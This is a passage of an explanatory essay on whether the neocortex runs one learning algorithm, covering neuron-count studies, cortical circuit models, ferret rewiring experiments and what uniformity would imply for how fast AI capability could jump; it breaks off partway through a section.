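# Does the brain's cortex run one learning algorithm, and what would that imply for the speed of AI takeoff?

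## The hypothesis and how it became an argument about AI

The neocortex, usually shortened to cortex, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In people it handles perception, voluntary movement, planning and language. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that the parts do different jobs mainly because they connect to different things. The American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed it in 1978. Some AI researchers later inferred that if one method underlies sight, speech and planning, engineers might need to find only that method, and AI might improve suddenly when they did.

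### The sheet and its parts

The human cortex is 2 to 4 millimetres thick and would cover about 2,600 square centimetres if unfolded, according to the University of Alberta's *Primary Somatosensory and Motor Cortex*. Anatomists divide it into six layers, numbered from the surface down, which differ in the cells they contain and in where those cells send their fibres. Most of the cells are pyramidal neurons, which excite the cells they contact. Most of the others are interneurons, which reduce the activity of nearby cells.

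The sheet is divided into areas, each with its own inputs, outputs and usual job. Primary visual cortex (V1) is the main entry point for sight, and primary auditory cortex (A1) for hearing. Korbinian Brodmann drew the classic map of areas based on the types and density of their cells, and his numbering is still used. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) explains that all voluntary movement passes through his area 4. Most information about touch enters through area 3. At a much smaller scale, neurons form narrow vertical arrays called minicolumns, and they connect more densely within an array than with their neighbours to the side. *Evolution of Columns, Modules, and Domains in the Neocortex of Primates* (2013) reports that minicolumns are present in every area.

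Signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Separate parts of the thalamus relay sight to V1 and hearing to A1. In the textbook account, the signal then arrives in layer 4, moves up to layer 3, and drops to layer 5, which sends the output. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, review evidence that the wiring is less orderly, with strong direct routes from layer 4 to layer 5, connections from layer 5 back up to layers 2 and 3, and thalamic fibres that drive layer 5 without passing through layer 4.

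A brain's learning algorithm is a rule that determines how the connections between neurons change with experience. The simplest textbook example is Hebb's rule, Δw = η·x·y, where w is the strength of the connection, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and η is a constant that sets how fast learning goes. Under this rule, cells that are active together become more strongly connected. The cortex surely needs more than this, but the formula shows that the rule for changing connections is distinct from what the circuit computes once they have changed. Granier and colleagues make the same distinction in their modelling framework, which gives each type of connection one function for how activity crosses it and another for how learning alters it. Two areas could follow an identical rule and still end up doing different work, one detecting edges and the other pitches, because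 they had received different input. The claim that the cortex runs one learning algorithm is therefore compatible with adult areas that behave very differently.

### From Mountcastle to Hawkins

Mountcastle became known in the 1950s, at Johns Hopkins University, for discovering that the cortex is organised in columns. His 1978 essay appears in Edelman and Mountcastle's *The mindful brain* (1982 edition), a book based on papers from a June 1977 neuroscience study programme. In the central passage, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he proposed that the small modules making up the neocortex process their input in a way that is "qualitatively similar in all neocortical regions". He added that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory ...". If he was right, anyone who worked out the local circuit in one place would have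 learned something about the whole neocortex. He also distinguished his idea from Karl Lashley's older doctrine of equipotentiality, which held that one part of the cortex can stand in for another.

Mountcastle's paper reached AI researchers largely through *On Intelligence*, a 2004 popular book by Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld-computer company Palm. Hawkins called the paper "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience", and Zhu's 2020 forum essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes his retelling of it at length. Hawkins wrote that the regions for hearing, touch, muscle control and language look so similar that trained anatomists cannot always agree on the differences, so perhaps the regions all perform the same operation. He wrote that any small differences come from what each region connects to, and that genes specify those connections. According to Hawkins, Mountcastle concluded from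 this that all regions share "a common algorithm". Elsewhere in the book, Hawkins says the cortex has a "clever learning algorithm" that finds whatever nested structure its input contains, such as notes within phrases within songs.

Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function, and that "algorithm" was Hawkins's word. The objection is fair, and the difference matters because a shared processing function need not be a learning algorithm. If every patch of cortex scaled its responses by the activity of its neighbours, a form of gain control that many areas do seem to share, that would be a common processing function, but it would tell an engineer very little about how the cortex learns to read or plan. Mountcastle could therefore be right about the local circuit even if Hawkins is wrong about the learning algorithm, and the forecasts about AI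 depend on Hawkins's claim.

Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, credited Hawkins with publicising the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, according to the forum post *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, and said that it had pushed him as a young researcher towards work that might lead to general AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told The Register for *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014) that Hawkins had "great insights" into the types of computation the brain must be doing, but that the algorithms in his software, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, had so far been "disappointing". Hinton preferred to start from methods that worked and make them more brain-like only where it helped. Hawkins thought this approach was a dead end. He said that deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, might turn out to be marvellous,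 but "it's not a brain theory". People who agreed that the cortex might use one general method could therefore disagree completely about whether AI was close to it.

### Three readings of the same tissue

On the single-algorithm reading, every area runs the same learning algorithm, and areas differ because of their inputs and connections. In terms of Hebb's rule, the formula is the same everywhere and η is nearly the same. If this is right, an area that receives another area's input early enough in life should learn to do the other area's job about as well. Genetic differences between areas should be minor or concern long-range wiring. Dean, Corrado and Shlens, then all at Google, defended the hypothesis with qualifications in 2012. Their best evidence came from the primary sensory areas, and they granted that it did not cover the regions behind language, abstract thought and control of one's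 own plans.

On the shared-template reading, the cortex has a common circuit plan and common learning rules, but genes set the cell types, parameters and wiring differently from place to place. The formula is the same everywhere, while η and much else vary. Buxhoeveden, writing on minicolumns, reports an earlier suggestion that all the small circuits of the neocortex may be subtle variations on one template. Granier and colleagues come close to this reading. They take the repetition of the same components and connection patterns to suggest a single "algorithmic motif", while acknowledging specialisations by area and by species. If this reading is right, an area given foreign input should learn part of the new job and keep visible traces of the old one, and gene maps should show the same broad kinds of cell tuned differently across areas. An engineer would have to copy both the plan and the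 settings, and nobody knows how many settings there are.

On the specialised-areas reading, different areas perform different computations, which genes largely lay down and learning only tunes. The psychologist Gary Marcus and two co-authors argued for something like this in *The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, *Science*, 2014). They pointed out that after nearly four decades neuroscientists still had no consensus that a standard cortical circuit even existed. Thomas Dean had himself defended the single algorithm two years earlier. Their companion paper, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), sketches an alternative, with circuits for hierarchical pattern recognition in sensory cortex, for working memory and for binding values to variables in prefrontal cortex, and for sequencing and coordinate transformation in motor cortex.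 They call the list a preliminary guess. If this reading is right, swapping inputs should work between areas that already resemble each other, such as two primary sensory areas, and fail if, say, input from the eye is sent to the prefrontal cortex.

Marcus and colleagues also weaken the argument from appearance that Hawkins relied on. The layers and cell shapes could be the same all over the cortex while molecular tags guided the last part of the wiring differently in each area, and ordinary anatomy would miss the difference. The tissue would look similar under all three readings, so the similarity is little help in deciding between them.

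Successful input swaps are also weaker evidence for a single learning algorithm than they seem. Zhu describes a rival explanation by analogy with stem cells, which start out alike and then specialise according to their location. Cortex might carry several genetic programmes and switch on the visual one whenever visual signals arrive. Ferrets whose eyes feed the auditory cortex would then grow something like a visual system there without a general-purpose learner. A cleaner test would use a task that evolution could not have prepared a programme for, such as reading.

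### Speed and jumps

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days and slow if it took decades to centuries.

A discontinuity, or jump, is a different quantity. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, defines it as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from past progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The size of a jump is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If a straight-line trend climbs by r points a year, a sudden gain of D points above the trend is a jump of D/r years. If a quantity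 grows exponentially, doubling every two years, an invention that multiplies it by eight is worth three doublings, or six years. AI Impacts gives the example of computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress.

The measure depends on which metric one picks and on judgement about how to extend the old trend. It is also uninformative for anything that starts from zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts treats such cases separately. The first AGI would be a jump in the number of AGIs in the same way. Forecasters want to know whether it would be a jump in something people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

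Growth can be very fast without any jump. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each step may come only a little sooner than the last, and the curve may still become extremely steep. AI Impacts does not strictly count this as a discontinuity, though it concedes that the effect could be much the same for people living through it. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also distinguishes speed from continuity, but people have often used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this with some reason. A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. The uniformity of the cortex is mostly relevant to whether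 there will be a jump, because a single cortical algorithm might be the one missing discovery.

### Five steps from uniformity to a jump

To get from Mountcastle's hypothesis to a jump in AI, all of the following have to be true:

(a) The cortex runs one learning algorithm.

(b) The algorithm is simple enough for people to find.

(c) Current AI does not already use it, or an equivalent.

(d) Partial versions of it achieve little.

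(e) Enough computing power to run it is available when somebody finds it.

Forecasters who discuss the cortex tend to focus on (a), but the argument also fails if any of the others is false. If (c) is false, no great discovery remains and progress depends on hardware and adjustment. AI Impacts says such progress would traditionally be expected to be continuous, though some dispute this. If (d) is false, systems with half the method will already be doing useful work before the rest arrives, so the final version will continue the trend rather than jump above it. (d) requires intelligence to be like a word processor, which AI Impacts gives as an example of something that is no use when half-complete. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, expects the opposite, with "merely very powerful" AI coming before incredibly powerful AI. If (e)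 is false, the first working version will be small or slow, and its abilities will grow at the same pace as chips improve.

Studies of brains bear directly on only (a). Even there, much depends on which areas researchers study, because the leap in AI requires an algorithm that also covers planning and language, and one confined to the primary sensory areas would cover only perception. Neuron counts may help estimate how much computing power (e) requires, but they cannot show whether that much will be available when it is needed. Steps (c) and (d) concern AI systems and how technologies develop.

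Step (b) is a mixed case. A common algorithm need not be simple, since evolution could have copied the same complicated circuit across the whole cortex. The algorithm may also be hard to identify. Dean and colleagues describe work by Andrew Saxe and co-authors on the primary sensory areas, in which several learning algorithms gave similar results and none was obviously superior. The cortex also depends on other structures, including the basal ganglia and the hippocampus, and an engineer might have to reproduce some of what they do.

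Genetics puts a rough ceiling on how complex such an algorithm could be. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen starts from the roughly 125 million DNA base pairs at which humans and chimpanzees differ. At two bits each, they hold 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes, for the sake of argument, that half of this information concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, about as much as 25 million words of English. A coarse description of every connection in a human brain would take around 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times more. Genes therefore cannot list every connection and must instead specify something more like a plan and some principles.

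The calculation leaves out what humans and chimpanzees share, which could be most of what matters. Counting the whole human genome, at 3 billion base pairs, raises the upper limit to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is small compared with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring, but still an enormous amount for anyone to discover by thinking. That limit is also compatible with the view of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Nielsen quotes, that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". Nielsen leans toward the opposite view, partly because he thinks optimism makes for better research, but he doubts that anyone will ever write the algorithm in a thousand lines of code.

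## Neuron counts and the search for a standard circuit

In 1978 nobody could directly test Mountcastle's hypothesis about what cortical tissue does, but researchers could count cells. If every area has the same number of neurons, in the same proportions and with the same wiring, it is more plausible that every area performs the same operation.

### Neurons in a narrow strip

Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, made the best-known count in favour of uniformity. An earlier study from the same Oxford group had turned up something odd. The monkey's motor cortex is much thicker than the touch cortex beside it, yet both had the same number of neurons from top to bottom. To see how far this went, Rockel and colleagues cut brains into sections 25 micrometres thick, stained them, and counted every neuron with a distinct nucleus in a strip 30 micrometres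 wide, from the surface down to the white matter. Each strip therefore lay under 750 square micrometres of surface, however thick the cortex was. They sampled six regions in mice, rats, cats, macaque monkeys and humans, with two or three brains per species. For three of the species, the average number of neurons per strip was:

| Region | Mouse | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 109 | 110 | 102 |
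| Touch | 112 | 109 | 104 |
| Frontal | 111 | 112 | 103 |
| Temporal | 111 | 110 | 108 |
| Parietal | 105 | 115 | 104 |
| V1 | 112 | 268 | 259 |

Outside primate V1, every average neuron count per strip in all five species fell between 102 and 115. Bigger brains had thicker cortex, but their cells were further apart. Primate V1 had about 2.5 times as many neurons per strip as other areas, while the neighboring visual areas had about 110. In the tree shrew, a small relative of the primates, the part of V1 that takes input from both eyes had 193 neurons per strip and the part that serves one eye had 110. Rockel and colleagues wondered whether combining the two eyes' signals needs extra cells, but their cats had no such excess.

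The group suggested that the same structural units make up the whole neocortex and that "the form of the processing might be essentially similar in all areas". They also reported contrary evidence from a 1955 study by Brody, which had found almost twice as many cells in one fold of the human temporal lobe as in most other places. They allowed that other specialised areas might turn out to have more cells too, though their own sample from the same fold showed no excess.

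### Recounts

A count of 110 neurons per strip is about 147,000 under each square millimetre. Rockel and colleagues also found that their processing shrank human tissue by 18 per cent in each direction. If the other species' tissue shrank as much, the corrected count is 147,000 × 0.82², or about 99,000 per square millimetre of fresh cortex.

*The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2008) challenged the result. According to the online encyclopedia Citizendium, it reported that the number of neurons per unit of surface varies about threefold among primates. Much of the later evidence against uniformity comes from the isotropic fractionator. In this method, researchers dissolve a piece of fixed brain into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei, use an antibody to mark the ones from neurons, and count the nuclei in a few drops under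 a microscope. From that count they estimate the total number of neurons in the piece, then divide by its surface area to get the number of neurons per unit of surface.

Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, applied this to 18 areas in four mice. The number of neurons under a square millimetre varied 4.5-fold, from about 25,000 in the orbital cortex, above the eyes, to 111,000 in the part of the touch cortex that serves the limbs. They took the surface areas from a standard atlas instead of measuring them in the same animals, so an error in the atlas or in the dissection would make the densities wrong too. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, sliced one hemisphere from a 65-year-old woman into 101 sections. They found about 20,000 neurons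 per square millimetre at the front, up to 70,000 at the back, and over 90,000 in V1.

Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, found a pattern in this variation when they reanalysed fractionator data that Collins and colleagues had collected from several primates. The number of neurons under a patch of surface rose smoothly from front to back by a factor of about five, while thickness varied only about twofold. In the baboon, primary sensory areas were also 1.26 times as dense as their position would predict. The gradient probably comes from differences in developmental timing, since new neurons in monkey embryos keep forming up to three weeks longer at the back of the cortex than in some frontal regions. If so, this difference in timing produces most of the variation, and genes need not specify each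 area's cell count separately.

*Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (Carlo and Stevens, 2013) repeated the 1980 study with modern stereology, a set of sampling rules that give every cell an equal chance of being counted, and confirmed the original result. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues quote the 2013 average as 94,000 neurons per square millimetre, close to the shrinkage-corrected figure from 1980.

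Both sides could be right about their own brains, because the choice of areas probably explains more of the disagreement than the counting technique does. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) got similar totals when they used stereology on V1 in one hemisphere of a chimpanzee and two versions of the fractionator on the other. Stereologists need places where they can count at right angles to the surface, and Carlo and Stevens looked at motor, touch, parietal and temporal areas. In the fractionator data from mice, counts for the comparable areas differ less than twofold, from about 60,000 to 111,000. The very low counts come mostly from regions that Carlo and Stevens did not sample.

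The two camps also disagree about what "uniform" means. The spread around Carlo and Stevens's average puts 95 per cent of values between roughly 73,000 and 115,000. Carlo and Stevens call that uniform, while Herculano-Houzel and colleagues describe it as variation of at least 50 per cent.

This does not settle the whole dispute, because Rockel's human frontal count, corrected for shrinkage, is about 93,000 per square millimetre, more than four times what Ribeiro and colleagues found at the frontal pole. The 1980 sample came from a different part of the frontal lobe. The later study lost some tissue in slicing, but the loss seems much too small to explain the difference. The number of neurons per square millimetre is probably constant to within a factor of two over much of the cortex, but it is not constant across the whole cortex.

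### The circuit, layer by layer

Equal neuron counts would be weak evidence for a standard circuit if the cells connected differently in each area. In 1989 Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a "canonical microcircuit", a minimal wiring plan for the cortex, based on recordings from the visual cortex of cats. It had three groups of cells: excitatory cells in the upper layers, excitatory cells in the deep layers, and inhibitory cells connected to both. In this scheme, the excitatory cells amplify a weak signal from the thalamus by exciting one another, and the inhibitory cells keep the activity from growing out of control.

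Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, give a fuller version, based mainly on sensory and motor areas in rats and mice. They sort the excitatory cells, which make up 80 per cent or more of cortical neurons, by where their fibres go. They keep the textbook route, from layer 4 to the layers above and then down to layer 5, and fill in the detail:

- Layer 4, where the main sensory signal arrives, gets little back from the layers that it feeds.
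- Layers 2 and 3 combine that signal with input from other cortical areas. Their cells fire rarely, connect to other areas and to the opposite hemisphere, and send a strong projection down to layer 5.
- Layer 5 contains the large output cells. They collect signals from the layers above, give little back, and fire more than any other excitatory type. In motor cortex many of them project to the spinal cord, and in visual cortex to the midbrain.
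- Layer 6 contains cells that project back to the thalamus. Most are nearly silent, and nobody is sure what they do, though experiments suggest that they turn the activity of other layers up or down.
- Layer 1, at the surface, is mostly a meeting place for fibres. Signals from higher areas and from other parts of the thalamus reach the upper branches of deeper cells here.

Inhibitory cells fall into three main families, each named after a molecule that its members make. Pvalb cells inhibit excitatory cells at the cell body, and Sst cells inhibit them on their branches. Vip cells mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells, so their activity can reduce the inhibition of excitatory cells.

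Harris and Shepherd compare cortical areas to hands and feet, which have the same kinds of bones in the same arrangement but different proportions. The largest differences they found were in layer 4, which is elaborate in sensory areas and rudimentary in motor cortex. Incoming fibres shape much of this difference during development. In rodents, for example, layer 4 of the touch cortex forms a separate cluster of cells for each whisker, and these clusters adjust if the animal grows an unusual number of whiskers. Outside layer 4, Harris and Shepherd saw little evidence that local wiring differs between areas. But this had not been studied thoroughly, since most of the detailed maps came from a few areas in rodents.

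Quantities vary much more. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* (2022) reports that one type of pyramidal cell has small, simple branches in monkey V1 and larger, more complex ones in each successive visual area. In marmosets, the density of one inhibitory cell type varies about sixfold between areas, and its share of all neurons varies too (*Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers*, 2024). Some of these differences have genetic causes. Harris and Shepherd's evidence best fits the shared-template interpretation.

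### Why wiring does not settle the computation

Two areas of cortex can share a circuit layout and still function differently. When a mouse runs, Vip cells become more active in both V1 and A1, and as far as anyone can tell, they inhibit the same kinds of cells in both areas. Yet running strengthens responses to sights in the upper layers of V1 and weakens responses to sounds in the upper layers of A1. Harris and Shepherd point out that in electronics, one circuit layout can serve as an amplifier or an attenuator, depending on the values of its components.

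A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that Vip activity rises by one unit and lowers Sst activity by a. Excitatory cells gain d·a, where d is the strength of the Sst inhibition that they have just lost. But Sst cells also restrain Pvalb cells, with strength c, so Pvalb activity rises by c·a. If Pvalb cells inhibit excitatory cells with strength e, the excitatory cells lose e·c·a. The net change is

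a·(d − c·e).

With d = 0.5 and c = 1, the excitatory cells become more active if e is 0.4 and less active if e is 0.6. The same cell types are connected in both cases, and only the strength of one connection differs slightly. (The real explanation for A1 must be more complicated, because running also makes the Pvalb cells there less active.) Even a perfect list of which cell types connect to which would not distinguish the two circuits or reveal the learning rule.

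Different circuits don't imply different algorithms, either. Many cells in the visual cortex respond only to edges at a particular angle. In cats, layer 4 cells get this property by adding up inputs from thalamic cells whose fields of view lie in a line. In tree shrews, layer 4 keeps the signals for light and dark apart, and selectivity for angle appears only in layers 2 and 3. The two circuits differ but produce much the same output. Differences in neuron number are even weaker evidence of different algorithms. An engineer can train a network layer of 1,000 units and another of 250 with the same learning rule, so even a fivefold gradient in neuron numbers from the front of the cortex to the back is compatible with a single algorithm running in areas of different capacity.

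Better wiring diagrams help with part of this. Williams reports in *Cortical Census* that a 2015 census of mouse visual cortex covered about 2,000 neurons and tested more than 11,000 possible pairs for connections. Ten years later, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, along with recordings of many of the same neurons' activity while the mouse watched films. The map showed that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within an area and between V1 and higher visual areas. Hebb's rule would produce this pattern, since cells that respond alike are active together, though genetic guidance could also contribute. The map also showed that inhibitory cells connect selectively to certain cell types. Both patterns are good candidates for repeated motifs. However, the volume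 comes from one mouse and contains only visual areas, so it cannot show whether motor or frontal cortex follows the same rules.

### Candidates for the common operation

A shared circuit also needs a shared job. Predictive coding is the best-known proposal. On this account each area tries to predict the activity of the area below it, and the lower area sends up only the errors. If the lower area's activity is x, the higher area's activity is r and the connection strengths are W, the prediction is W·r and the error is

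e = x − W·r.

The higher area quickly adjusts r to reduce the error. More slowly, each connection changes by η·e·r, which is Hebb's rule with the error in place of one cell's activity. The theory is an attractive candidate because it supplies both a computation and a learning rule, and neither depends on whether x comes from the eye or the ear. The cortex has the fibres from higher to lower areas that the theory needs, but they could also carry signals about attention or context, so their presence is only weak evidence for it.

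In the talk *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus (2014) doubts that the search for one operation will succeed. He grants that uniformity is a reasonable idea, since cortical areas look surprisingly alike. He also cites work by Sean Hill and Henry Markram in which knowing the cell types in a patch of rodent touch cortex was enough to predict about 75 per cent of the variation in its connections. But he objects that there is no agreed circuit, and that a simple one would not seem to need so much variety, with perhaps 700 or 800 kinds of neuron and hundreds of proteins at the junctions between them. He concedes that a single, very complicated circuit could be consistent with this variety.

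The alternative he developed with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean treats the cortex as an array of configurable blocks. Each block can perform several operations, and its internal settings determine which. Evolution may have produced the blocks by copying an ancestral circuit and letting the copies diverge, as it has often done with genes and body parts. Long-range connections and incoming signals specialise the blocks further.

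Marcus's main positive argument came from language. He described simple neural networks that learn to copy a string of binary digits. If the training examples are all even numbers, the last digit is always 0, so the network never learns to output a 1 in that position and gets the last digit of odd numbers wrong. People grasp "repeat what you were given" as a rule and apply it to new items, and in some experiments newborns do too. Marcus inferred that the brain must have machinery for handling variables, beyond layers of pattern detectors. Marcus and colleagues added, also in 2014, that deep learning had made little progress on reasoning or natural language, which was fair then but no longer is. Large language models stack many copies of one kind of block and train them all with one rule, so uniform machinery can evidently learn language, though the cortex may learn it differently.

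The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, goes through the ten computations that Marcus and his co-authors had listed as fundamentally different. In his account, the common algorithm builds small predictive models and combines them, so that "purple" and "jar" make "purple jar". He treats some of the ten, such as gain control and the routing of information, as parts of this algorithm. He treats others as side effects. Working memory, for example, could be models fading gradually after use. He attributes much of decision-making to the basal ganglia, which lie outside the cortex. He sketches how variable binding, the hardest case, might work, with "you" and "jump" filling the noun and verb slots of a sentence model, but admits that he has not thought about it in depth. Byrnes later added a warning that the post contains mistakes and confusions.

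Even so, the reply shows that ten textbook headings need not correspond to ten mechanisms. But defending step (a) this way makes step (b), that the algorithm is simple enough to find, less likely, because an algorithm that includes gain control, routing, sequence learning and variable binding is more complex than the phrase "one algorithm" suggests.

The two sides are also closer than their titles imply. Byrnes accepts that settings differ from area to area, and compares them to hyperparameters, the values an engineer fixes before training a network. Marcus and his co-authors say that settings select the operation. As the toy calculation shows, the difference between adjusting an operation and changing it can be slight. In practice, the two views differ on what should happen when tissue has to do another area's job. Byrnes expects that visual cortex with motor nerves coming out of it could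 control movement, though not quite as well as motor cortex.

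## Ferrets whose eyes were wired to the auditory cortex

Byrnes predicted what visual cortex would do if it were connected to motor nerves. Experimenters have tried an easier swap, between two senses. From the 1980s onwards, Mriganka Sur and colleagues, later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), raised ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes. The result is probably the most cited evidence that the cortex is uniform.

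### The surgery

Fibres from the eye normally run to the visual thalamus and to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Sound signals reach the auditory thalamus by a separate route. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes an operation on ferrets one day after birth. The surgeons destroyed the superior colliculus and cut the auditory thalamus off from its usual input. Some of the eye's fibres, having lost one of their targets, grew into the space left in the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the primary auditory cortex (A1).

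The surgeons did not touch the cortex or the fibres running to it from the thalamus. At that age, these fibres have not yet entered the cortex proper, and the long sideways connections within the cortex have not begun to grow. A1 therefore received visual signals from the start. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the role of experience by removing it, for example by sewing an eyelid shut. Such experiments can show that the cortex needs input, but not that a particular pattern of input determines what the cortex becomes.

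People usually call these ferrets "rewired", but Marcus and colleagues point out that nobody connected the eye to the auditory cortex directly. The surgery relied on the growing fibres' guidance system, and partly on chemical signals that the visual and auditory targets share. The same surgery might fail with a target that lacks those signals.

### Edge detectors in A1

Each cell in normal V1 responds to one patch of the visual scene, called its receptive field. Many cells are selective for the angle of an edge, and some also for the direction of movement. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) reports the same properties in single cells recorded in the A1 of rewired ferrets. These cells were about as selective for angle and direction as cells in normal V1. A1 also had similar proportions of simple cells, which need the edge at an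 exact place in the receptive field, and complex cells, which respond to it anywhere in the field. But the receptive fields were larger than in V1, the visual responses were weaker, and the cells took longer to react when the researchers electrically stimulated their input fibres.

Sharma and colleagues measured selectivity with an index that runs from 0 to 1. If a cell fires at rate R(θ) when the animal sees stripes at angle θ, the index is

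|Σ R(θ)·e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ).

Each response can be drawn as an arrow of length R, pointing at twice the angle of the stripes because stripes at 0° and 180° look identical. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths. If a cell fires 20 times a second for horizontal stripes, 10 times for each diagonal and 4 times for vertical stripes, the diagonals cancel and the index is (20 − 4)/44, or about 0.36. A cell that fired equally at every angle would score 0.

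On this index, 42 cells in rewired A1 did not differ significantly from 48 cells in normal V1. Neither did 31 cells in the anterior auditory field, a neighbouring area that gets signals from both the auditory thalamus and A1. Mean firing rates were also nearly the same, at about 14 spikes a second in all three areas, which is hard to reconcile with the weaker responses Roe and colleagues had found. Sharma and colleagues imaged the cortex before placing their electrodes, which may have led them to more responsive cells.

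### A coarser map

In normal V1, cells that prefer the same angle sit together in small domains, and the pattern repeats about every 750 micrometres. At some points the domains for all the angles meet, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Active cortex reflects light slightly differently from resting cortex, so Sharma and colleagues could photograph the pattern while the animals looked at stripes. In four rewired ferrets, A1 had the same kind of map, including pinwheels. The same method detected no visual signal in the A1 of two normal ferrets.

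The rewired map was much less orderly than the map in normal V1. It had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in three normal ferrets, and its domains were larger and repeated less regularly.

The team also traced horizontal connections, the long fibres that run sideways within the cortex. They injected a tracer at one spot, and it travelled back along the fibres to mark the cells that connect to that spot. In normal V1 the marked cells form many small clusters. In normal A1 they form a broad band, which follows the line of cells tuned to the same pitch. The connections in rewired A1 were somewhere between the two:

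| | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Size of clusters | Smallest | Intermediate | Largest |
| Regularity of spacing | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |
| Direction of the longest spread | Side to side | Side to side | Front to back |

These connections also followed the new map. In rewired A1, the marked cells matched the map for the injected spot's angle (a correlation of 0.62) better than the maps for other angles (0.47). The gap was wider in V1 (0.73 against 0.44). As in the MICrONS mouse, Hebb's rule could explain why similar cells are linked.

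The rewired ferrets had well-tuned cells in a messy map. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which Weliky and Katz gave V1 abnormal input by artificially stimulating ferrets' optic nerves. The cells became poorly tuned, but the map looked normal. Together, the experiments suggest that the tuning of single cells depends mainly on the input, while the layout of the map depends more on the tissue. This is roughly what the shared-template reading predicts. The comparison is shaky, though, because the artificial stimulation began late in development and may have been too crude to disturb the map.

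The shortcomings of rewired A1 may also have little to do with auditory tissue. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of the eye's fibres to the auditory thalamus come from slow-conducting W cells, whereas V1 gets its input from X and Y cells. (Desgent and Ptito (2012), in *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, write that all three types take part.) The fibres from the auditory thalamus to A1 also kept their original arrangement, which sorts pitches along a line and is ill suited to a two-dimensional scene. Even a perfectly general learner would do worse with poorer input and unsuitable wiring. The single-algorithm reading is compatible with such differences, so the coarser map is only weak evidence against it.

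The ferrets also lost some of their hearing when they gained the extra vision. Some sound signals still reached A1, but Pallas (2017), in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, reports that cells there needed louder sounds to respond and responded to a wider range of pitches than normal. The usual map of pitch had almost vanished. Pallas suspects that a two-dimensional map of visual space and a one-dimensional map of pitch interfere with each other.

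### Did the ferrets see or hear the light?

Edge-detecting cells in A1 would matter less if the ferrets could not use them, or if they heard the light as noise. According to an old view of the senses, activity in a brain area always produces the same kind of sensation. Pallas Lab gives the example of pressing gently on a closed eyelid, which makes people see flashes although no light has entered the eye. If that view were true, activity in A1 should have made the rewired ferrets hear the light.

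Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this on ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere. Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the scene, so the experimenters could choose which one saw a light by placing it to the left or right. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the logic. The ferrets first learned to go to one side for a reward when the normal hemisphere saw a light, and to the other side when they heard a sound. When the experimenters then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went to the light side, rather than the sound side they would have chosen if they had taken it for a sound.

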